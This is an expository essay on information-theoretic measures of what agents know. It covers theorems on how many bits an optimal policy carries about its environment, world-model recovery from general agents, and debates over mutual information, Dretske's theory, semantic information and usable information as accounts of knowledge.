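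The other step is to show that ties have probability zero. The difference in reward between two policies is a real-analytic function of the transition probabilities, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of probability zero. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing, for any two policies, an environment in which one collects more reward than the other.

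The m^n policies are therefore equally likely, so H(Π) = n log2 m. The environment determines which policy is optimal, so H(Π|E) = 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information, I(Π;E) = n log2 m, which proves the theorem.

The number doesn't depend on which states carry the rewards. It is also the same whether rewards are totaled over a fixed number of steps, averaged over the long run, or summed with less weight on later ones. The exception is a policy that acts for only one step and can't start in some states, because what it would do in those states doesn't affect its reward.

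Twenty bits is very little compared with all there is to know about the laws. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 state-action pairs, each with 9 independent transition probabilities, for a total of 360 numbers. Specifying even one of them exactly would take infinitely many bits.

### Bits per action and bits per policy

In the same environment, an action can carry at most log2 4 = 2 bits about the present state. As the state changes, each new action can provide new information about it, so 1,000 actions could carry up to 2,000 bits about the states. But an onlooker who sees both states and actions learns 2 bits about the laws the first time each state comes up and nothing when it comes up again, so the total stops at 20 bits once all ten states have appeared.

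The onlooker also needs different background knowledge in the two cases. Inferring the state from an action requires knowing the policy, while inferring the laws from the policy requires knowing the goal and that the policy is optimal for it.

Of the 1,048,576 policies in this environment, four take the same action in every state. Their actions carry no information about the state, but learning that one of these policies is optimal still provides 20 bits of information about the laws, the same as for any other policy. If all ten states were equally common, optimal policies would have an average of 1.75 bits of information about the state.

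| Policy | About the state, per action (bits) | About the laws, in total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind player who avoids the special string | 0 | 0.046 |
| Player who copies the secret string | 5 | 0 |
| Mouse, with the boxes in random order | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse, with the yellow box always on the left | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal policy with 10 states and 4 actions that always takes the same action | 0 | 20 |

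### How the number depends on the assumptions

A policy of this kind can carry at most n log2 m bits, whatever the prior, because there are only m^n such policies and H(Π) can't exceed the logarithm of their number. Harwood and colleagues prove that the policy reaches this maximum under any prior density that stays the same when the actions are relabeled, including when they are relabeled differently in different states.

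The mouse's prior doesn't meet this condition. With the boxes in random order, the mouse faces two states and has two actions, so the maximum is 2 bits. It carries only 1 bit because a single rule covers both states, so once the onlooker has seen what the mouse does when the yellow box is on the left, the onlooker can predict what it does when the box is on the right. The blind player in the guessing game falls much further short, with 0.046 bits out of a possible 5, because 31 of the 32 entries are equally good.

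A uniform prior assigns probability zero to every environment in which two actions have exactly the same effect or some transition never happens, including any maze with solid walls and the guessing game. This prior is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but people who study a real environment usually know that it has some structure of this kind. They may then learn much less than n log2 m bits from the optimal policy.

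Full observability determines how long the list of actions is. If the ten states produced only two distinguishable observations, a policy without memory would be a list of two actions and could carry at most 4 bits. Harwood and colleagues leave partial observation, memory, randomized policies and nearly optimal policies to future work.

A small example suggests how near-optimality would change the result. A machine has two levers, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and all pairs of probabilities are equally likely. A player who always pulls the better lever carries 1 bit of information about the machine. Another player accepts any lever whose payout probability is within 10 percentage points of the best, and if both qualify, tosses a coin once and sticks with the result. Both levers qualify on 19 percent of machines, where the choice depends only on the coin, so this player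 carries 0.81 bits.

The onlooker must also know the goal. If half of all mice look for cheese and the other half avoid it, the onlooker learns nothing about the rule from a mouse that always opens the yellow box. This is the private coin example again, with the mouse's taste in place of the coin. In larger environments, doubt about the goal may matter less. If the onlooker in the 20-bit example thinks the policy is equally likely to maximize or minimize the reward, the policy still carries 19 bits. As long as the goal is independent of the laws, uncertainty about it can't reduce the mutual information by more than the goal's entropy. But that entropy may be very large, because any list of actions is optimal for someone whose only goal is to take exactly those actions.

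### Inferring the laws from many goals

A policy for a single goal carries a limited number of bits, but an agent that can pursue many goals may reveal much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to work out the environment's transition probabilities from the actions an agent chooses when it is given different goals.

One can find the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′ by giving the agent an either-or goal. The agent has to return to s and take action a a fixed number of times. Its first action commits it to reaching s′ either at most r times or more than r times, and it succeeds if that happens. A good agent chooses the more likely outcome, so its choice switches as r increases.

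Suppose that p is 0.3 and the agent makes ten attempts. The chance of at most two successes is 38 percent, so for r = 2 the agent should bet on more than two. The chance of at most three is 65 percent, so for r = 3 it should bet on at most three. An onlooker who sees the agent switch between r = 2 and r = 3 can conclude that p lies between 0.259 and 0.355. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, the switching point carries 3.4 bits about p. With 100 attempts it carries about 6.7 bits, and this amount grows without limit as the number of attempts increases.

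Agents don't have to be perfect for this to work. Let d be the greatest number of successive subgoals in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.3, a failure rate of 10 percent and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.068. An agent with a failure rate of 90 percent allows equally good estimates if it can handle goals of 901 steps.

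Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the estimates still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Under Harwood and colleagues' formula, an optimal policy for a single reward in an environment of this size carries 20 × log2 5 ≈ 46 bits. The many-goal method estimates all the transition probabilities, of which 1,900 are independent.

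The goals used in the proof make the result less surprising. Harwood and colleagues call them unnatural, and each one is close to a direct question about a transition probability, which the agent answers with its first action. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of such goals. This makes the theorem stronger, since the agent doesn't have to be good at everything, but the conclusion then depends on competence at these particular tasks. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* reaches a similar conclusion for agents with a narrower range of aims, whose policies encode the effects of only the actions those aims involve.

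Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step, its choices set no bounds on any individual transition probability. This is compatible with the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, which gives n log2 m bits even for a single step if every state is a possible starting point, because a choice can give information about probabilities without bounding any of them. In the example of the two levers, a player who pulls the left lever reveals that it is at least as good as the right one. That is 1 bit about the pair, and it raises the onlooker's estimate of the left lever's probability from 1/2 to 2/3, but the probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

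### Randomized choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is deterministic and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions but requires a failure rate below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that always chooses between the two sides of an either-or goal by coin toss already achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, though its choices carry no information about the environment.

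When the result is extended to hidden states, an onlooker can still recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, even if all states look the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after its first action the agent can move at random, since it will eventually make all the required attempts without noticing that it has. Only the first choice requires competence, and for that the agent needs to know p but not which state it is in. It therefore has information about the laws and none about the state. This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without its choices depending on the transition probabilities.

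In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the limit on the agent's worst failure rate with a limit on its average shortfall over a set of tasks. He also shows that an agent's bets on whether an event will happen don't determine the event's probability, even if every bet is correct, because the agent makes the same bet when the probability is 0.6 as when it is 0.9. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning, the point at which it switches reveals the probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error is at most 0.05.

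Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns hidden states rather than laws. Somebody puts a coin in one of two drawers while an agent watches, then closes both, so the room looks the same either way. If the agent's memory is also the same either way, the agent can't do better than chance when it later bets on which drawer holds the coin. An agent that reliably wins such bets must therefore have a memory that differs between the two cases.

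### From behavior to a model

Whether these theorems show that a successful agent must have a model of its environment depends on what counts as a model. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent, and Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the encoded model for planning or anything else.

The simplest way to store the 20 bits is as the policy itself. A list of ten actions, with four possibilities for each, takes exactly 20 bits. A device that follows the list doesn't need to represent any transition probabilities, and it can't predict what would happen if it took a different action. If the rewards moved to other states, the list would generally not help in choosing actions. The information is about the environment only in the sense that someone who knows the goal can use the list to rule out environments.

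Richens and colleagues make a related objection to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which claims that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. They argue that the theorem shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, so even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. They don't accept such a policy as meaningful evidence of a model. The same objection applies to taking n log2 m bits as proof of a model, since a constant policy can carry all of them.

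Their own result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because an onlooker can use the recovered probabilities to simulate the environment and plan for new goals. But it is the onlooker who calculates those probabilities. An agent could in principle store a long table of first actions, one for each either-or goal, and never combine them into an estimate of p. This design is unlikely for an agent that can handle a very wide range of goals, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their length, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

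Researchers have to examine an agent's internal workings to find out how it stores and uses the information. For neural networks, they look for patterns of activity that correspond to states of the environment, alter those patterns, and check whether the network behaves as if the environment had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this method can also be circular, because expecting the behavior to change consistently comes close to assuming that the network has a causal model.

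## Whether mutual information amounts to knowledge

The simplest way to turn mutual information into a theory of knowledge is to treat the two as the same thing. Knowing about X would then just mean sharing information with X, and the number of bits shared would be how much one knows. These two claims are separate, because knowledge might consist of shared information even if the number of bits were a poor measure of it.

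Flint (2021) began a debate about the first claim on the web forum LessWrong by asking, in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, what it means in purely physical terms for knowledge to accumulate in a region of space. The commenter duck_master came closest to accepting the claim, calling mutual information "basically the right definition" of knowledge about the world.

The restriction to the world matters because mutual information can't measure knowledge of mathematical facts. duck_master reports having had no idea what 384,384 × 20,201 was before typing it into a calculator, and knowing afterward that it was 7,764,941,184. The product never varies, so, like the rules of the guessing game, it can't have mutual information with anything. For such facts, duck_master suggests testing knowledge by what someone answers when asked, or how they would bet.

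### What a computer's casing picks up

Most of the debate was about the opposite problem, mutual information without knowledge. Flint imagines a computer inside a shipping container that has to find an object with a camera and store the object's position. We could run this many times with the object in different places and compare the computer's final state with the object's position. The mutual information between them would rise as the computer did its work. We could measure this without knowing how the computer encodes positions, or even that it is a computer.

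But light from the object also falls on the computer's casing. Each photon that hits the casing may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the casing's microscopic state also gains a lot of mutual information with the object's position. If mutual information were knowledge, even a rock would gain knowledge of everything that shines on it.

Flint's other example is a computer that maps its own processor with an electron microscope. It seems to be gaining knowledge of itself, but the mutual information between any X and itself is

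I(X;X) = H(X) − H(X|X) = H(X)

which is the computer's whole entropy, before the mapping as well as after it. A rock has perfect information about itself in the same sense. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because mutual information takes no account of whether the information is useful and accessible.

The self-knowledge example depends on treating the whole computer as both the knower and the thing known. If X is the processor's wiring and M is the part of memory where the diagram will go, I(X;M) is zero at first and rises as the mapping proceeds. Flint had hoped instead to solve the problem by comparing the zeros and ones in the computer with its detailed physical state. But in the discussion of *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a reader pointed out that the physical state determines the zeros and ones, so the mutual information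 between the two is just the entropy of the zeros and ones. Flint agreed that the problem remained.

The casing is harder to explain away. Varma replies that the marks on it depend on much more than the object's position. If we are uncertain about everything else that affects the light, the marks are noisy and may tell us little or nothing about the position. Someone who knew about the other influences could learn more from the marks, as we do from photographic film.

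The reply is right about any single mark, but noise can average out over many marks. Suppose the object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each of a million spots on the casing has a mark that indicates the correct side 50.1 percent of the time, independently of the other spots. One mark carries only about 0.000003 bits, yet a majority vote of all the marks is right about 98 percent of the time. A disturbance would remove the information completely if it reversed all the marks together half the time, but real disturbances need not act on all the marks together.

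duck_master accepts that the casing and the rock have knowledge, but relative to a level of description. A rock described atom by atom knows about human affairs, while a rock described by its shape and chemical makeup doesn't. Another commenter makes a related observation, that the casing's information disappears if we measure a little less precisely, while the computer's survives. This does separate the casing from the computer. It doesn't separate the computer from a video camera that records all day, because the recording is also easy to read at the level of zeros and ones. Flint objects that such a camera would have more knowledge than a person, who is much better able to build models of the world and act on them.

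Another reply keeps the definition and builds on it. One commenter proposes that knowledge in the most basic sense is just mutual information, so that a sleeper "knows" about any event that slightly rearranges the sleeper's cells. The commenter then calls the information accessible, relative to a goal, if it makes its holder better at pursuing that goal. Flint liked the simplicity of this but answered that it requires a definition of a goal. The proposal is consistent and close to how information theorists use the word "knowledge", but most of what we ordinarily mean by knowledge now has to come from the added notions of accessibility and goals.

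### Actions instead of regions

I(X;A) measures what a policy does, not everything that happens inside a region of space, so it handles the casing quite well. The casing stays in place wherever the object is, so its behavior carries no information about the object, whatever its electrons are doing. The puzzle about self-knowledge doesn't arise either, because the action isn't part of the state.

Flint gives a clearer example of the difference. A go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects its course a little, and drives on, while its sensors record everything to a hard drive. A second kart watches the track with a camera and plans its turns, but the first kart's hard drive has more mutual information with the track than the second kart does. If we compare only the steering, the second kart ranks higher because it steers for the turn ahead, whereas the first responds only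 to walls it has already hit.

Mutual information isn't sufficient for knowledge even when it is measured using actions. A weathervane that turns without error to any of eight equally common wind directions has 3 bits of mutual information with the wind, but hardly anyone would say it knows where the wind is coming from. Refusing to call its turning an action because the wind simply pushes it requires a distinction between acting and being pushed. I(X;A) can't supply that distinction, because someone has to decide what counts as A before calculating it.

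Flint tried to supply more of what mutual information leaves out by defining knowledge through its effect on successful action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) considers a computer that must find a satellite and has enough power for only one transmission. Before the computer has observed anything, the chance that it will succeed is about the same wherever the satellite is. Just before it transmits, it will succeed only if the satellite is where it has aimed. The more the computer has found out, the more its success depends on the world being one particular way.

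This suggests testing an agent by letting it get used to one environment, moving it suddenly into another, and comparing its performance there with what it would have achieved if it had been there from the start. If a right turn became a left turn at the last moment, the kart that plans ahead would do badly because it would already have begun to turn right. The kart that bumps into walls would do as well as before, whether or not it had its hard drive.

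In the guessing game, the equivalent is to replace the secret string with a new random one after the player looks but before the player enters anything. The copier's success rate falls from 100 percent to about 3 percent, while a blind player's doesn't change. The player who always enters the bitwise opposite normally never matches but would now match about 3 percent of the time, so that player's knowledge is negative by this test.

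Flint rejects the test using the example of a sailing ship whose crew accurately maps a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the map, so no action ever depends on it, but anyone aboard would have seen knowledge accumulating. I(X;A) has the same defect, because it misses knowledge that never affects an action. Flint cared about unused knowledge for a practical reason. He wanted to be able to find out whether a robot vacuum cleaner had a model of human psychology before the robot acted on it.

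One commenter sees no difficulty, because the ship acquired information and then lost it. Charlie Steiner, in another comment on Flint's post, argues that we count the map as knowledge because we expect maps to be legible to the people around them, even if nobody reads this one. A third commenter, johnswentworth, offers a way to make such potential use precise. He thinks of an agent as choosing an action for every possible state of the world, with the constraint that it must act the same way in states it can't tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron must treat them the same way. A note identifying the kind he has removes that constraint, whether or not he uses it.

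On this view, an agent's knowledge is the range of policies open to it, and the policy it carries out may use only part of that range. The map made it possible for the drowned crew to steer differently along different coasts. The corresponding quantity is I(X;M), the information held in memory. But I(X;M) also counts in full the recording on the kart's hard drive, which the kart cannot use. Steiner's "legible" and Flint's "accessible" both describe what that recording lacks.

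### Whether more bits mean more knowledge

The second claim was that the number of bits measures how much a policy knows. This holds in the guessing game, where every digit matters equally and the copier clearly knows more than a player who sees only two digits. Outside such cases, ranking policies by bits often misjudges which one knows more.

Flint compares four sources of knowledge about chemistry: a textbook, the journal papers one could work out its contents from, the raw data behind the papers, and the apparatus one could use to produce the data. Each source answers more yes-or-no questions than the one before. With the apparatus, one can even find out how much a particular flask weighs. But someone who wants to know which reactions will produce a certain molecule would rather have the textbook, because it gives the answer with far less effort.

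Flint was responding to a commenter named Lorenzo, who defined the knowledge in a region as the number of yes-or-no questions about X that an observer with access to the region could confidently answer within a fixed amount of effort. Under this limit, a rock contains little knowledge because reconstructing anything from its atoms is so hard. Lorenzo also saw that redundant questions need to be excluded. Otherwise one could inflate the count by asking whether an apple weighs less than 10 kilograms, less than 10.1, less than 10.2, and so on.

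Effort isn't the whole explanation. Flint mentions a piece of wood carved with a record of the moon's position on many nights. The record is simple and easy to read, but it gives its owner much less power to act than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics. Someone who has memorized a thousand random decimal digits has about 3,300 bits, while a doctor needs only one bit to tell which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. Chris_Leong, another commenter, doubts that knowledge can be defined well without reference to a goal, since the importance of a fact varies so much with the context.

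The number of bits is a good measure of how many possibilities somebody can rule out, but it measures how much they know only when the possibilities matter about equally and the information is about equally easy to use.

### Truth and content

Knowledge requires true beliefs, but mutual information can be high even when a policy's beliefs are false. The player who enters the opposite of the string has all 5 bits of mutual information. She might misread every digit and sincerely enter what she thinks she saw, or she might read every digit correctly and want to lose. She has five false beliefs in the first case and five true ones in the second, but P(A|X) is the same in both, so the mutual information is too.

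In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tried to base a theory of knowledge on information while accounting for truth. On his definition, a signal carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knew, but below 1 given only what the receiver already knew. In his theory, somebody knows that p if this information causes them to believe that p.

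By this definition, the entry 10111 from the player who copies two digits carries the information that the string begins with 10, but not that the third digit is 1, even when it is. When the misreading player sees 01001, the string is certain to be 10110, so her reading carries the information that it is 10110. But she believes that it is 01001, which is false. Information in Dretske's sense can't be false, so no information could have caused her belief in the right way, and she doesn't know the string.

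Dretske held that Shannon's averages can't provide the content of a signal. Shannon's theory describes how well a channel works over all its possible messages, whereas a person who hears a fire alarm learns something from that one signal. Two signals can also carry equal amounts of information about different things. Dretske still used amounts of information, but only for single events. A fire that happens on 1 day in 1,024 generates 10 bits, and a signal must carry all 10 to carry the information that there is a fire. An alarm that raises the probability of fire only to one half carries 9 bits, so by Dretske's standard it doesn't carry that information.

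Dretske had reasons for requiring certainty, though it is a demanding standard. If the threshold were a probability of 99 percent, a signal that made each of five digits independently 99 percent certain would carry the information about every digit but not about the string, because the chance that all five are right is only 95 percent. Dretske also thought that if A carries the information that B, and B carries the information that C, then A should carry the information that C, which only a probability of 1 guarantees. If ten people pass on a binary digit and each has a 1 percent chance of reversing it, every link meets the 99 percent threshold, but the last report is right only 91 percent of the time.

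One objection to requiring certainty is that real instruments are never perfect. If a sensor misreads a binary digit once in a million times, its readings don't make the digit certain, so by Dretske's definition they carry no more information about its value than a coin toss would. Yet the mutual information is almost 1 bit for the sensor and 0 bits for the coin toss. Dretske's response was that we should compute the probability with the normal conditions of the channel held fixed. When we read a pressure gauge, for example, we assume its spring hasn't weakened unless there is some reason to suspect it has. This preserves a great deal of everyday knowledge, but it makes information depend on which possibilities are worth taking seriously, and Shannon's theory provides no way to decide that.

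Another objection is that many useful signals are far from certain, even under normal conditions. If the chance of ice is only 50 percent when the salt truck goes out, the truck doesn't carry the information that there is ice. Yet a resident who sees it and drives slowly is responding sensibly to evidence. One could relax the definition and let a signal carry information about whatever it makes more probable. The content of the truck's appearance would then be the new set of probabilities, P(x|a), and the pointwise information would measure how far each one had moved. But when the truck went out and there was no ice, the resident would have received information in favor of a falsehood. The relaxed definition would therefore lose the link between information and truth, which was the reason for Dretske's definition.

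Requiring certainty also makes knowledge a yes-or-no matter again. A policy that matches a fair binary digit 89 times in 100 has about half a bit of mutual information with it, but never carries the information that the digit is 1. A policy that copies the digit in half of the rounds and openly passes in the others also has half a bit, yet it carries the full content whenever it doesn't pass. This distinction seems right for a theory of what somebody knows on a given occasion, but when we compare imperfect policies, it discards nearly everything that mutual information was meant to measure.

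### Information needed to stay in existence

If usefulness separates knowledge from mere correlation, we have to say what the information is useful for. Economists and engineers usually choose a goal, such as profit or accuracy, and count the information that helps to reach it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, but not necessarily for the system. Another approach appeals to evolution, so that a small black spot in a frog's visual field means a fly because frogs that snapped at such spots tended to eat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a definition that doesn't depend on a system's history and also covers things that never evolved.

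They therefore use a goal that belongs to the system: to go on existing. They measure continued existence, or viability, by the negative of the entropy of the system's state. A living animal stays within a small range of states, and a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in any small range.

The definition then works by comparison. One takes many copies of the system in their environments, and scrambles some or all of the correlation between system and environment by exchanging environments among the copies. After a fixed time, one compares their viability with what it would have been otherwise:

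value of information = viability without scrambling − viability after complete scrambling

amount of semantic information = the least mutual information one can leave in place without changing the viability

The rest of the mutual information consists of "meaningless bits," and semantic efficiency is the meaningful share of the total.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a bird that hides food in a forest and remembers where. Suppose the food is equally likely to be at any of eight trees, which stand in four pairs, and the bird also remembers whether the nearest rock is gray or red, with both colors equally likely. The bird then has 3 + 1 = 4 bits of mutual information with its surroundings. If we move birds at random between forests, many will starve, so the information has value. But suppose a bird that finds nothing at the tree it remembers always has time to search the other tree of the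 pair. Then swapping the two trees of a pair or changing the color of the rock would not make any bird starve. The bird only needs to remember the right pair, so its semantic information is 2 bits and its semantic efficiency is 2/4, or one half.

By contrast, moving rocks between fields doesn't make them crumble sooner, so their information has very little value. The same is true of the computer's casing. Hurricanes need a constant supply of energy from warm water, but a hurricane moved to a different stretch of warm ocean would last about as long. The value can also be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it, and would live longer if its information were scrambled. This bacterium corresponds to the player who enters the opposite string.

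This test closely resembles Flint's, since both move a system away from the environment it has adapted to. They also share a similar weakness. If the ship with the map was certain to sink, scrambling the map would not have affected the crew's survival, so by this definition the map contained no semantic information over that period. The definition also leaves out most of what people know for its own sake, such as the names of the kings of France, because knowing them probably doesn't help a person live longer.

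The amount of semantic information also depends on several choices, including the length of time considered. A bird that has lost its food may be no worse off after an hour but dead after a year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave these choices to the researcher, and suggest that the relevant times for human beings run from about a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, to about a hundred years. They also discuss finding agents automatically by choosing the system, period and starting distribution that maximize the measure. Semantic information is therefore a reasonable account of why an organism gathers information, but a rather narrow account of knowledge.

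### Information an observer can use

Flint also complained that mutual information ignores accessibility as well as usefulness, because it measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would break the code, but they may be useless to a reader with limited computing power.

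Xu and colleagues describe an observer by a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. In the notation for policies, each rule f takes an action a and gives a probability f(x|a) for each state. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set can achieve:

H_V(X|A) = lowest average of log2 [1 / f(x|a)] over the rules f in V

H_V(X) is the same for an observer who doesn't see the action. The usable information is the difference:

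I_V(A→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|A)

The observer must always be free to ignore the action, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if state and action are independent, and it equals I(X;A) if the observer may use any possible rule.

Suppose a sender encodes a fair binary digit as a string of five binary digits, chosen at random from those with an odd number of 1s if the original digit is 1 and an even number if it is 0. The string has 1 bit of mutual information with the original digit. An observer who can read only four of the five digits learns nothing about the original, because every combination of four digits is equally likely whether the original was 0 or 1. If someone else counts the 1s and writes down "odd" or "even," the observer can use that, so the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Usable information therefore doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues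 regard this as an advantage, because it accounts for the fact that decoding a message helps the person who wants to read it.

Unlike mutual information, usable information is also asymmetric. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. An observer with limited time can predict such a function's output from its input, but not its input from its output.

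The framework also covers some older measures. If the observer can fit only straight lines with a fixed bell-shaped error, usable information is proportional to the share of the variance that a linear regression explains. Such an observer learns nothing from the alarm that sounds when a room is too cold or too hot, because the alarm's correlation with the temperature is zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, a 2026 paper, applies the idea to neural networks and notes that a network may encode something so nonlinearly that the total information is high but the usable information is low. Restricting the observer also makes measurement easier. If the set of rules is simple enough, Xu and colleagues can guarantee a margin of error for an estimate from a finite record, while no such guarantee is possible for large amounts of mutual information.

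As with mutual information, the average can hide losses in single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the pointwise version can be negative, when a predictor would have done better in that case by ignoring what it saw.

Usable information fits Flint's examples better than the other quantities considered here. The casing provides practically none to any ordinary observer. The map provides a good deal because the crew could read it, and the ship's sinking doesn't change that. An engineer with the right software can use the recording on the go-kart's hard drive, but the mechanism that steers the kart can't, which explains why we hesitate over whether the kart "has" the information.

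The remaining difficulty is that the answer depends on the observer. A paper map in a drawer has usable information for anyone who can read it, but we wouldn't say the paper knows the coastline. To ask what a policy itself knows, we would have to treat its decision process as the observer and its memory as the signal. That requires looking inside the policy and deciding which part reads the memory. For a thermostat or a bacterium, there may be no clear line between the part that holds the information and the part that uses it.
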